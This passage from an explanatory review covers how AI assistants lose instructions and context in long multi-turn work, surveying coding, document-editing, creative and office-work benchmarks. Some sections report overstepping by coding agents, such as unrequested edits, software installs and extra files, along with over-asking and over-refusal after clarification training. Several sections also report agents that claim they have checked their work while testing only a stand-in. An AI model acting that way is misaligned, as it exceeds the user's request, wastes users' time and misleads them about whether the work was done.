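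Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*, found that rewarding single answers can also make a model repeat itself. They compared models before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, telling them to try again after each wrong answer. The share of new answers fell in every model, from 78.0% to 65.7% in one large model and from 38.0% to 15.4% in a much smaller one. A model the researchers trained themselves gave the same wrong answer five times in a row on about 70% of the problems it never solved.

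Their explanation is that training concentrates probability on a few answers. If q(y) is the probability of answer y, the chance that two independent attempts match is the sum of q(y)² over all answers. With ten equally likely answers, the chance is 10 × 0.1² = 10%. If one answer has a probability of 90% and another has 10%, the chance is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. The calculation assumes that the model ignores the feedback, since training only on first attempts does not reward using it.

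But rewarding one reply at a time can also improve whole conversations. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, using the same judges and scoring rules. One copy earned rewards for single replies within real conversations. The others earned them for whole conversations of up to five turns with a simulated user. That user was either an ordinary model told to play a person or a model trained on real users' messages. The table gives average scores out of 100 when the copies talked to different simulated users:

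| The assistant's training | Role-playing user | User trained on real messages | Second user, trained on other real messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 68.5 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| Single replies | 87.8 | 80.9 | 80.9 |
| Conversations with the role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| Conversations with the first user trained on real messages | 88.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 |

Training on single replies added about 20 points in the last two columns, and the best training on whole conversations added only about two more, so the single-reply reward is unlikely to be the whole problem. However, the copy trained on single replies learned from the later turns of real conversations. A lack of such conversations in training may do more harm than the way developers score the replies, but this experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

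None of these experiments involved retraining a leading commercial assistant, so the claim that the same cause explains the behaviour of ChatGPT or Claude is still an inference. The best evidence is also about guessing and repetition, not forgotten rules.

### Rewarding the whole conversation

To score a possible reply, CollabLLM has GPT-4o-mini play a user with a hidden goal and continues the conversation for a few turns. The reward is the average, over these simulated continuations, of

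task success − length penalty + interactivity.

The length penalty grows with the number of tokens up to a maximum of 1, and another model rates interactivity from 0 to 1. Looking two turns ahead struck a good balance between quality and the amount of computation. The researchers used these rewards to train Llama 3.1 8B, partly on pairs of better and worse replies.

The trained model solved 16.5% of hard maths problems, compared with 12.5% for the same model with a prompt that encouraged questions. The pass rate of its code was 13.0%, compared with 11.0%. These are gains of 4 and 2 percentage points, or 32% and 18% in relative terms. In a study with 201 people writing documents, CollabLLM raised their satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%.

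When a conversation is scored only at the end, it is hard to tell which turns contributed to the result. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains a second model, a critic, to score each turn. The critic has access to the correct solution during training, so it can identify a question that will uncover a missing requirement. The assistant, which has no access to the solution, learns from pairs of replies that the critic has ranked.

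In the main task, the assistant has up to ten rounds to question a simulated colleague and write a Python function, which must pass ten hidden tests. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 22.4% of tasks before training and 40.4% after, matching GPT-4o. Training on whole conversations without a critic reached 34.4%, and training with a critic that couldn't see the solution reached 31.2%. All the colleagues in these experiments were models.

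In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models on five kinds of interactive task, such as planning a trip or persuading someone, and held back three others for testing. The models first imitated conversations by GPT-4o and then practised with Qwen3-32B simulating the user. The scoring method that worked best adds up the rewards from each turn, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, with γ usually below 1 so that early progress counts for more.

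This raised the average score of Qwen3-4B from 0.29 to 0.53, but most of the gain was on the tasks it had practised. In a new guessing game, it went from 20 to 25 correct out of 41, and on search questions from 107 to 108 out of 125. It did better in the guessing game with real people than with a simulated user, because people gave more generous hints. Those hints might have helped the untrained model too, but the paper doesn't compare the trained and untrained models with real people.

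### Whether the gains reach real people

An assistant can learn the habits of its simulated user instead of learning to help people. In the table above, the copy trained with the role-playing user scored 88.5 with that user but only about 73 with the two more realistic ones. Suh and colleagues then had 283 people write with two assistants side by side and choose the better reply at each turn. People preferred the copy trained with the role-playing user to the original model 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the copy trained with a simulated user based on real messages to the original 58.1% of the time.

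Using a larger model to play the user didn't help, but training a larger model on real messages did. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) also reports the best results with simulated users that learned their behaviour. Role-playing can still be useful, since CollabLLM used it and did better with real people on similar writing tasks. But when an assistant improves with the simulated user it was trained with, that is only weak evidence that it will improve with anyone else.

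*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to ask about details missing from a request for an image. A simulated user knew the full description, and the reward was the share of the hidden details that appeared in the assistant's final version. The paper also reports a test with 76 real people and points out that UserRL's had only five.

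With one question per hidden detail, training raised the share of details recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. Without questions, training made almost no difference, so the improvement came from asking better questions rather than guessing better. The 76 people then tried to recreate photographs by writing a request and answering questions for as long as they liked. With the trained model they answered 2.8 questions per image instead of 4.9, finished in 440 seconds instead of 534, and got closer matches. The average gain in image similarity was still small, at 0.016 with the trained model and 0.009 without it, on a scale that goes up to 1. People could also see the photograph throughout, whereas the officer may not know yet what the finished chapter should look like.

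### Using the model's own single-message answers

A model that does well when it gets the whole request in one message can serve as its own teacher. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) first trains a model to wait for missing details or ask about them. It then runs two copies of the model on the same problem. The teacher gets every detail in one message, and the student gets them over several turns. Once the student has all the details, training moves its probabilities for each token of the answer towards the teacher's.

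Llama 3.1 8B initially scored 71.5% on maths problems given in one message and 44.7% when they were split across messages. Practice at waiting and asking raised the score on split problems to only 55.6%, while the full method raised it to 71.7%. Across five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the full method recovered 75% to 100% of the loss. Most of the gain carried over to database queries and tool calls with at most 201 extra examples per model. However, the training lowered the smallest model's score on single-message problems by 7.6 points.

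So much of the loss in split requests is a habit that training can change, although this doesn't prove that earlier training created the habit. Other methods work along similar lines:

- *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) adds a reward for answers that the model would also be likely to give to the complete request.
- *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) withholds details in some practice conversations, so that the model learns to decline to answer.
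- *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces* (2026) trains a model to rewrite a short note at every turn. This recovered up to 60 points on school maths and carried over to harder maths and long documents without further training.

### Too many questions, or too few

A model trained to ask clarifying questions may ask unnecessary ones. In one test, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model, but it also did so on 28% of clear questions, up from about 10%. One participant in the study complained that it asked for information they had already given, which is the kind of failure the training was meant to reduce. In *Found in Conversation*, the first stage of training made models too reluctant to answer.

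Training can also leave a model asking too few questions. When M R and colleagues let their model decide when to stop, it usually asked fewer questions and recovered 7 to 13 points less of the missing detail. During training, the number of questions had been fixed, and the reward had covered only what to ask. A model can also ask a good question and then mishandle the reply. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that answering well after the clarification is now the main difficulty.

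### Rules that have to last

Training a model to respond to feedback could make it too quick to change its answers. Liu and colleagues reward a correct answer less the later it comes and penalise repeated answers, which improved accuracy over several turns by up to 14%. But their simulated user says "try again" only after a wrong answer, and the conversation ends as soon as the answer is right. The training therefore includes no cases where the model should keep a correct answer after an objection. If the officer doubted the £2.1 million figure, a model trained this way might change it just because of the objection, though the researchers didn't test this.

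In most of these experiments, the simulated user's requirements also stay the same throughout. *Found in Conversation* includes a small test in which the user gives false values and later corrects them, and one trained model performed about as well as before. That is encouraging for the budget change, but a model also has to learn which earlier instructions still apply after a new message. For example, if the officer asks for a friendlier chapter, the model should change the tone but keep the British spelling.

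To train an assistant to keep following early rules, the reward would have to check at every turn that it still does, including after requests that encourage breaking them. None of these methods has such a reward, and their practice conversations are short, with at most five turns in the experiments by Suh and colleagues, ten in SWEET-RL and 16 in UserRL. The best assistant in Suh and colleagues' tests became more specific and clearer but no better at keeping to required lengths and formats. An assistant trained with these methods may therefore ask excellent questions at the start of a project and still break an early rule weeks later. *StateWise* comes closest to training for lasting rules, since its model learned to keep its own list of them.

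## What happens in long software projects

Software projects provide the best records of the harm these failures cause. Developers save every version of their code, some publish their conversations with coding agents, and a program can test whether a feature that worked last week still works.

### Corrections in real sessions

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of sessions from developers who publish their code on GitHub and had installed a logging tool from the company Entire. The tool records each conversation and tracks which lines of each commit (a saved version of the code) came from the agent. The collection first appeared in April 2026, and by September it held almost 18,000 sessions and 229,000 user messages, or about 13 messages per session.

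Of all the code the agents wrote, 59.4% ended up in a commit, and users deleted about 30%. The researchers checked 100 deletions by hand to see whether the code had returned in another form, and in 92 cases it hadn't.

In 45.7% of turns in Claude Code sessions, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something was broken. Including turns in which users interrupted the agent raises the share to 50.2%. The agent stopped to ask a question in about 3% of turns.

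The "correction" label also covers users who change their minds or add new information, and no label records whether the agent had lost an earlier instruction. The frequency of corrections therefore doesn't show how often agents forget. In one session, the user corrected the agent, but it kept adjusting the wrong animation setting, which looks like context loss. In another, the user pointed out a data field that the agent had overlooked, but the user may never have mentioned that field before.

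The labels are also rough, because a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, assigned them. In a test on 100 messages, its labels matched those of human annotators 79% of the time on whether a message was pushback, and 67% of the time when the kind of pushback also had to match.

Most sessions still went reasonably well. Another model rated 87.5% of them at 50 or more out of 100, and human annotators did the same for 88 of the 100 sessions they checked. But 50 is a low bar, since the scoring guide allows scores of 50 to 69 even when a significant part of the job is unfinished. Sessions with frequent corrections can still produce decent results, because users often get what they want by correcting the agent.

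The developers in the collection are early adopters of a new tool, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own project. Users who abandon all of an agent's work never commit the log, so some of the worst sessions are missing. The average rating was 73.2, but if a fifth of all sessions were missing and would have been rated zero, the true average would be 58.6.

In the first release of *SWE-chat*, 44% of agent-written code survived, and users pushed back or interrupted in 44% of turns. Both figures have since risen, but the number of projects also more than tripled and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%, so the change may reflect different users as much as better agents.

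### A user who reveals requirements gradually

Logs don't show how a session would have gone if the user had explained everything at the start. To test this, *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 75 programming tasks both with the whole specification in one message and through a simulated user who revealed it gradually. The tasks came from three existing benchmarks, and each had a way of grading the finished code.

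The simulated user is modelled on the most common type in SWE-chat, an exacting expert who writes short, casual messages. The user opens with a vague request, approves a plan and then inspects the agent's files after each revision, raising one problem at a time until the agent has all the requirements. In one task, the user first asks for a way to carry several data streams over one connection. The user waits until after seeing the code to add that it must keep exactly six usage counters with particular names.

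The table gives the percentage of tasks solved and the average cost per attempt:

| Model | Whole request at once | Revealed gradually | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7 | 26.7 | $5.09 → $11.80 |
| GPT 5.5 | 48.0 | 24.7 | $2.78 → $9.84 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3 | 17.3 | $2.55 → $7.40 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3 | 14.7 | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3 | 18.7 | $2.96 → $6.10 |

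The two best models lost about half of their successes, a drop far too large to be due to chance. Sonnet's drop was small and could easily be due to chance.

GPT 5.5 then labelled the causes of failure in 287 unsuccessful runs, with more than one label allowed per run. These are the shares of all labels:

- Forgotten requirement, about a third: the user asked for something in an earlier turn and the agent never built it.
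- Technical bug, about a third: the agent understood the requirement but wrote faulty code.
- Misunderstanding or bad assumption, about 14%.
- Missing requirement, about 12%: the simulated user never mentioned something the tests checked.
- Regression, the small remainder: a later change broke something that had worked.

In one run, the agent forgot the user's requirement to notify a program that had lost its place in a message queue. When the user later asked for a way to manually promote another program to that place, the agent added the promotion but left out the notice.

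A "forgotten requirement" in this sense is context loss rather than instruction forgetting, because the agent never met the requirement. Regressions, the rarest label, are closer to instruction forgetting. The forgotten item can also be a small part of the job. GPT 5.5 and both Claude models eventually addressed more than 90% of the goals on average, by another model's count, but an agent can fail the task by missing a single detail.

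The 12% come from flaws in the benchmark. In one case, the user asked for a function with two inputs, but the tests called it with only one, which the agent could not have known.

Revealing requirements one at a time seems to account for only four to seven points of the drop of more than 20. With a more cooperative simulated user, who tended to give the requirements in bulk, GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 each solved 29.3% of the tasks, compared with 25.3% and 22.7% when the same model played the exacting user. Each score comes from a single run of 75 tasks, so this estimate is rough. The rest of the drop may come from details that the simulated user left out or reworded, or from the extra planning and reporting that the conversation required.

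The results also depended on which model played the user. Opus 4.8 solved 22.7% of tasks when Claude Opus 4.7 played the exacting user and 30.7% when GPT 5.5 did, perhaps because GPT 5.5 inspected the work more thoroughly and passed on more of the requirements.

### A user who reports what still fails

In another benchmark, agents succeeded much more often when they had further turns. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 agents 72 bug-fixing tasks. A simulated user describes a problem, often vaguely and sometimes with a wrong guess about the cause. Tests run after every turn, and the user then reports something that still doesn't work. The session ends when all the tests pass or the agent reaches the limit, which is five turns for tasks with one bug and eight for tasks with two.

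These are the percentages of tasks that four of the agents had solved by each turn:

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Turn 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.5 | 38.9 | 55.6 | 77.8 | 81.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0 | 56.9 | 66.7 | 79.2 | 80.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.9 | 47.2 | 62.5 | 75.0 | 76.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 18.1 | 27.8 | 36.1 | 51.4 | 56.9 |

These numbers can't go down, because each run ends once the agent fixes the bug, so it has no later turn in which to break it again. In SWE-Interact, by contrast, the agent has to preserve what it built while the user keeps asking for changes.

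The two benchmarks also use different baselines. The first turn in UserSWE is a low baseline because the opening message is incomplete and 22 of the tasks contain a second bug that the user brings up later. SWE-Interact compares conversations with a complete request. Both effects can be real, since SWE-Interact measures what users lose by not explaining everything at the start, while UserSWE measures what they gain by continuing after an incomplete start.

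Feedback is the other big difference. The user in UserSWE knows from the tests what still fails, while the user in SWE-Interact can read the code but not run it. UserSWE also used newer models, though that can't explain why success rises so steeply within a session.

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, make a more direct comparison possible. They ran 12 models on the same 61 tasks in three ways, always with the same final requirements and tests. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed:

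| How the user gives the task | Average of 12 models | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in one message | 40.3 | 59.0 |
| In stages | 51.6 | 68.9 |
| In stages, with reports of what fails | 64.1 | 72.1 |

Failure reports helped the agents, as in UserSWE. Giving the task in stages also worked better than giving it all at once, the opposite of the result in SWE-Interact. Some of the gain probably came from the agents having more turns to work in.

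What each stage requires may also matter. Here, each stage adds something the agent can build and keep, such as connected shapes in a drawing program and then connectors that follow the shapes when the user drags them. In SWE-Interact, the opening request is vague, so the agent makes choices that later messages overturn. If this explanation is right, developers can safely split a big job into well-defined parts, but should avoid describing the whole job vaguely and filling in the details later.

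### Later changes that break earlier work

Feng and colleagues kept checking requirements after the agent had met them. Of those they could recheck, 11.4% later failed. If a project had three such requirements and each failed independently at this rate, the chance of losing at least one would be about 30%.

Repairs were also unreliable. When a stage failed after the agent's first attempt, the agent received up to two rounds of failure reports, but it fixed everything in only 15.4% of cases. When it did fix the reported fault, another requirement the user had already stated was still unmet 20.9% of the time.

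An agent can break earlier work without forgetting the instruction behind it. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 542 small Python tasks, each taken through the same eight turns, such as adding input checks, caching results and restructuring the code. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of tasks lost behaviour that had been correct earlier. The researchers examined 384 failures by hand and found that the main cause was new code conflicting with an earlier requirement, ahead of simple context loss. The models were older, such as GPT-4o, so current agents probably have lower failure rates.

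*RepoTrace* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes such a conflict in a larger project. The user asked for changes to how a program undoes a failed operation. A human programmer had solved this by editing one script. The agent instead rewrote a shared file that handled many commands and left out an unrelated one, "validate", which then stopped working. Across failed rounds after the first, 55% of the agents' edits to source files were in files the human solution hadn't touched. Not all of these edits were mistakes, since there can be more than one good place to make a change.

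*EvoCode-Bench* (2026) has 26 tasks of 5 to 15 rounds, in which requirements change and sometimes conflict. In an analysis of its failures, Liu and colleagues report that the pass rate dropped from 46.7% in early rounds to 7.7% in later ones. The scoring explains part of this drop, because a later round passes only if everything still required from earlier rounds also works.

### Changes nobody asked for

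Agents make unrequested changes even in response to a single short request, when there is no long history to lose track of. In a long project, such changes can look like forgotten instructions, especially if the user once told the agent to leave something alone.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured this on about 7,400 small jobs, such as writing one function or moving it to another file. In the tasks that involved writing a function, GPT-5 changed the function's existing description, which it should have left alone, in 50.5% of cases with one agent program and 59.3% with another. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 2.2% of cases. It more often made unnecessary changes to the computer's set-up, such as installing software (9.8% of cases), and created unrequested files (4.7%).

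Some of these changes are trivial, and the models are no longer current. But a developer who finds an unexpected edit after 200 turns can't assume the session's length caused it.

When Do and colleagues added guidelines and purpose-built tools to two of the agent programs, unwanted behaviour fell by 52% in one and 32% in the other. If an agent can replace a single function without rewriting the whole file, it has fewer chances to change something else by accident.

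### The developer's time

Two agents can deliver the same result but need very different amounts of attention from the user. In the tests by Feng and colleagues, the simulated user sent an average of 1.9 to 4.0 failure reports per task, depending on the model. Four models each completed 43 of the 61 tasks but differed in how early they got each stage right. Allowing corrections also increased the tokens used per run by 47%.

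*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 109 tasks from real sessions, with a simulated user who has the original user's aims and corrects the agent when it goes off course. Stronger agents generally succeeded more often and needed fewer corrections, so a better model may save its user time as well as produce better code.

In SWE-chat, sessions in which the agent wrote over 99% of the committed code took a median of 10.7 minutes per 100 committed lines, compared with 5.5 minutes when the user and the agent both wrote code. The sessions with almost entirely agent-written code also cost about three times as much. The times exclude coding that users did before or after the session, and nobody has measured how much of the extra time was spent repeating lost instructions.

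### Rerunning the earlier tests

Ma and colleagues tried several ways to stop later turns from breaking earlier work, and only one helped every model. In that method, the software reran the earlier tests after each turn. If the new code failed them, the software restored the last version that had passed and let the model try once more. This raised the quality of the final code from 75.8% to 87.9% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 31.6% to 47.3% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

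A second approach is to tell the agent which code implements each requirement. Before every change, Liu and colleagues' system lists for the agent the files that other files depend on and the code that earlier requests may have affected. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, this cut the average number of regressions by 57%. The share of rounds in which everything worked rose from 16% to 37%, so most rounds still failed.

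The simplest safeguard for a developer is to have the agent write a test for each requirement as soon as the code meets it, and run all the tests after every change. The tests have to use the software as a person would. In 75% of the failed runs that Feng and colleagues examined, the agent had either skipped such a check or tested a stand-in for the real software. In one example, an internal function passed the agent's test, but the live program still used the old code.

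Tests of the finished code also miss most rules about how to work, such as "ask me before changing the database".

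## What happens in long document and creative work

A programmer can rerun tests after every change, but the officer has no such tests for the finance chapter. If the assistant alters a grant figure while reordering the paragraphs, the chapter still reads well. Over dozens of rounds of editing, errors like this can build up even if the assistant never forgets an instruction.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured this kind of damage. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, came out in April 2026 and covers 52 kinds of work document, including accounting ledgers, recipes, fiction and sheet music.

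### Making an edit and undoing it

To grade an edited document, researchers usually need a correct version to compare it with. Writing one for each of DELEGATE-52's 2,125 editing tasks would have taken a very long time, so each instruction comes with a second one that reverses it. A model that carries out both perfectly ends up with the original document.

The tasks belong to 310 "work environments". Each has a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, usually five to ten editing tasks, and another 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files that the tasks don't need. One environment contains the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. One of its tasks works like this:

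1. In a new session, the model receives the ledger and splits it into separate files by type of expense.
2. In another new session, the model receives those files and merges them into one ledger in date order.
3. A program compares the result with the original ledger.

If the model copies a payment of $412 as $421 in the first step, the merge will almost certainly keep the error, and the comparison will show it.

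The researchers chain ten such pairs together, which makes 20 edits. The score after k edits is

RS@k = sim(s, ŝ)

where s is the original document, ŝ is the document after k edits, and sim measures their similarity from 0 to 1. Each kind of document has its own program for calculating sim. For a recipe, it is a weighted sum:

sim = 0.4 × ingredients + 0.4 × steps + 0.2 × tips

If a model preserves all the steps but scores 0.9 on ingredients and 0.5 on tips, the recipe scores 0.36 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.86. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but writing the 200 g as 0.2 kg doesn't.

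### What remained after 20 edits

These are the scores for six of the 19 models that Laban and colleagues tested, as percentages:

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

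The top three models lost about 25% of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 models was about half. A short trial would not have predicted every result, since Kimi K2.5 and GPT 5 were level after two edits but 16 points apart after 20.

Most of the damage came from a few bad edits, although the averages suggest a slow decline. Laban and colleagues found that a single pair of edits lowered the score by ten points or more at least once in 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55% of GPT 5.4's. These large drops accounted for more than 80% of each model's losses. So a user could see several clean edits in a row, stop checking, and then lose a large part of the document in the next one.

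The researchers also separated missing content from content that was present but wrong. If a ledger of 100 entries comes back with 95 and scores 0.75, they attribute 5 of the 25 lost points to deletion and the other 20 to corruption. Deletion explained 70% to 73% of the damage by the weak models GPT-4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% of the damage by Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The method is rough because a model that drops one entry and invents another leaves the count unchanged. Still, the results suggest that a strong model can keep a document the same length while making its contents wrong.

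The results also varied with the kind of document. With Python code, 17 of the 19 models still scored at least 98% after 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in only 11 of the 52 domains. Models generally did better with repetitive, structured files than with ordinary prose, so good results with code are weak evidence of how the same assistant will treat the finance chapter.

### What makes the damage worse

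Laban and colleagues changed one condition at a time to see what affected the losses. These are the results for GPT 5.4:

| Condition | After 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | 94.3 | 71.5 |
| Without the unneeded files | 94.7 | 77.8 |
| With tools | 89.2 | 68.3 |
| Size test: documents of about 1,000 tokens | 97.3 | 91.4 |
| Size test: documents of about 10,000 tokens | 90.1 | 59.9 |

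The last two rows come from a separate set of documents in five domains, with no unneeded files, so they can be compared only with each other. Unneeded files and document length both had a much larger effect after 20 edits than after two.

Surprisingly, all four models tested did worse with tools, by about 6 points on average. But the models could only read, write and delete files and run Python scripts, so to change one passage they had to either write a script or write out the whole file again. GPT 5.4 used scripts for 45% of its edits and wrote out the whole file for 49%. The result is therefore weak evidence about products that change a selected passage in place.

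GPT 5.4 also lost more content when the tasks varied. In a smaller comparison, it ended with 66.9% of the content when they varied and 87.1% when it repeated the same pair of edits ten times. Repetition may also explain why losses slowed down in the main test, where most documents had fewer than ten tasks and the later pairs were often repeats. If every pair had done as much damage as the first, GPT 5.4 would have ended with 0.943¹⁰ ≈ 56% of the content, not 71.5%. The officer's requests over three weeks would be more varied than the tasks in the main test.

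The losses didn't stop at 20 edits, either. After 100, GPT 5.4 had 58.7% left.

### How far the results apply to ordinary projects

Each edit in DELEGATE-52 takes place in a fresh session with complete instructions, so the model has no earlier conversation to forget. The scores measure damage that accumulates in the document. In a real project, forgotten instructions and lost context would add to this damage, and the problems can make each other worse. If the assistant miscopies the volunteer count in week one, it may read the wrong number from the draft in week two and repeat it in the summary.

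In other ways the test is harsher than ordinary work. Many of its edits restructure the whole document, and nobody looks at the result until the end, whereas the officer would notice if half a table disappeared. Laban and colleagues didn't have people do the same tasks, so we don't know how much a careful human editor would lose. *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a later clarification from Microsoft, describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test that doesn't measure whether users get the results they want. It adds that commercial systems can reduce the damage with checks and specialised tools, but gives no figures for this.

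The test can score incomplete edits too highly because they are easier to undo. In a sample of about 12,400 edits, the model carried out only part of the instruction 17% of the time.

The results are also getting old, since the newest model tested is GPT 5.4, from March 2026. Scores rose from 14.7% to 71.5% in the 16 months between GPT-4o and GPT 5.4, so current models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra may well do much better.

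### Newer models editing Word files

Some newer models do well at single, precise edits. *WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on 642 tasks in Microsoft Word, such as making a word bold or adding labels to a chart. A program then checked whether the file had the requested change and whether certain other parts, such as the surrounding text, had stayed the same.

The table gives the percentage of tasks completed correctly by four of the agents and by three people, on average:

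| | Single edits | Several edits at once |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 87.5 | 84.4 |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6 | 61.5 |
| Kimi Code with K3 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| ZCode with GLM-5.2 | 58.2 | 39.6 |
| People | 85.2 | 69.4 |

Claude Code did slightly better than the people on single edits and much better when a task combined several. Combining edits hurt the people's performance more than that of three of the four agents, so these results don't support treating mistakes in complicated edits as a weakness specific to AI. But these were short tasks on test documents, so they don't show whether a file stays intact through weeks of changes.

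*WordEval* also catches errors that are invisible on the page. An agent might type bullet characters instead of creating a Word list, which looks right until someone adds an item or changes the indentation. In the annual report, the assistant might type "Table 3.2" as plain text where the earlier reports used an automatic caption. The label would be correct until the officer inserted another table above it.

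### Creative work

In creative work it is especially important to distinguish lost context from poor quality. An assistant that designs a dull poster hasn't necessarily lost track of anything, but one that brings back a logo the client rejected last week has lost track of that decision. Likewise, a novelist may find an assistant's sentences too similar to each other, which is a problem of quality, while a character's eyes changing from green to brown is a problem of lost context.

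DELEGATE-52 includes a group of creative and media files, on which GPT 5.2 scored 94.4% after a single pair of edits. It scored higher on science and engineering (97.3%) and code (95.6%), and lower on structured records (91.5%) and everyday documents (89.9%). So creative files were not unusually fragile in this test, at least at first. However, the group includes files such as playlists, which have far more structure than a story.

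The method also excludes many creative requests, because an instruction such as "make this scene more tense" has no exact reverse. Fiction needed a scoring method designed for creative writing, so a low score there may partly reflect weaker prose and not only missing plot facts.

Pictures degraded much more than text. Laban and colleagues had nine image models edit six photographs, for example by giving trees autumn colours and then making them green again. No model scored above 64% after two edits, and the best scored 30% after 20. These are serious changes, since converting a picture to black and white typically lowers the score by only 20 to 40 points.

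Some of the loss was unavoidable, however. Once a model has replaced a plate of chicken with salmon, the new picture doesn't show what the chicken looked like, so even a perfect model couldn't restore it exactly. In the text tasks, the researchers made sure that the reverse instruction could recover everything, so the scores for pictures and text aren't really comparable.

A different test, in *Déjà-VAE* (2026), avoids part of this problem. It measures how far the background of a photograph drifts over ten successive edits, and what happens when a user asks for no change fifty times in a row. In one example, the user adds objects to a scene one by one and then removes them all. By the end, one method had erased a parked car from the original photograph, and others had shifted the colours and distorted the garage. The paper's proposed correction removed the added objects and kept the scene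 intact. A designer without such a correction is probably safer returning to the original image and requesting all the wanted changes again than continuing to edit the latest version.

### Long fiction

Writing a long story requires several kinds of memory. An assistant needs to recall only one fact to give a character the right eye colour, but to write a conversation in chapter 20, it may need to know which characters have learned the secret by then, who is injured and who has left town. Keeping up with facts that change as the story goes on is called state tracking, and Yen and colleagues found that even GPT-5.6 Sol gets clearly worse at it by 128,000 tokens. A novel of 90,000 words is about 120,000 tokens, before counting drafts or conversation.

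Assistants probably make more mistakes about what each character knows than about names or eye colours, but this is only an inference from tests with code and lists. To test it directly, researchers would have to plant facts in a long manuscript, change some of them as the plot develops, and check later chapters against the current facts.

Voice is harder to test because an author can change the narrator's voice on purpose, and readers may disagree about whether a passage fits. As with preference drift, it would also matter whether the author or the assistant had changed.

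None of the studies described here follows writers, designers or musicians through a project lasting weeks, so they can't show how often these failures happen in practice or how much harm they do. Impressive single results can't show this either. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (November 2026) described giving Claude Fable 5.2 one prompt and receiving a video with a twist ending that seemed close to the work of a human expert. That is good evidence that the model can do creative work, but the task involved no earlier decisions to remember and no feedback to follow.

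### Office work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies progress in AI, has tested models on its own employees' work. The tasks range from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders apply the same standards to the models as Epoch does to its staff, and a score of 100% means that Epoch would be happy to hand the task over to the model.

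*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November test met that standard. In an earlier round, the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the graders' criteria, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones.

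For one of the open-ended tasks, designing a graphic, Hong and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's style to follow. It produced a chart cluttered with far too much information, while Epoch's own designer made a simple one. The model may have failed to apply the style because of the same weakness that led coding agents to copy an unwritten convention only a third of the time, or it may simply be worse at design.

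Epoch mostly measures quality, though, and its tasks are not long collaborations, so the scores don't show how often a model lost track of something. Epoch also dropped one task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates basic charts in its own work.

Another benchmark, ORGWorld, comes closer to the problem of following rules during long work. It puts agents through simulated nine-hour workdays in which their duties change and they must follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. According to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. The completion rates alone don't show whether an agent failed because it forgot a rule or because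 it couldn't do the work.

Epoch's scores and ORGWorld's completion rates also don't measure how long users spend correcting mistakes or explaining things again. A draft that meets 65% of the criteria might need five minutes of corrections or a complete rewrite.

### When the user's correction is wrong

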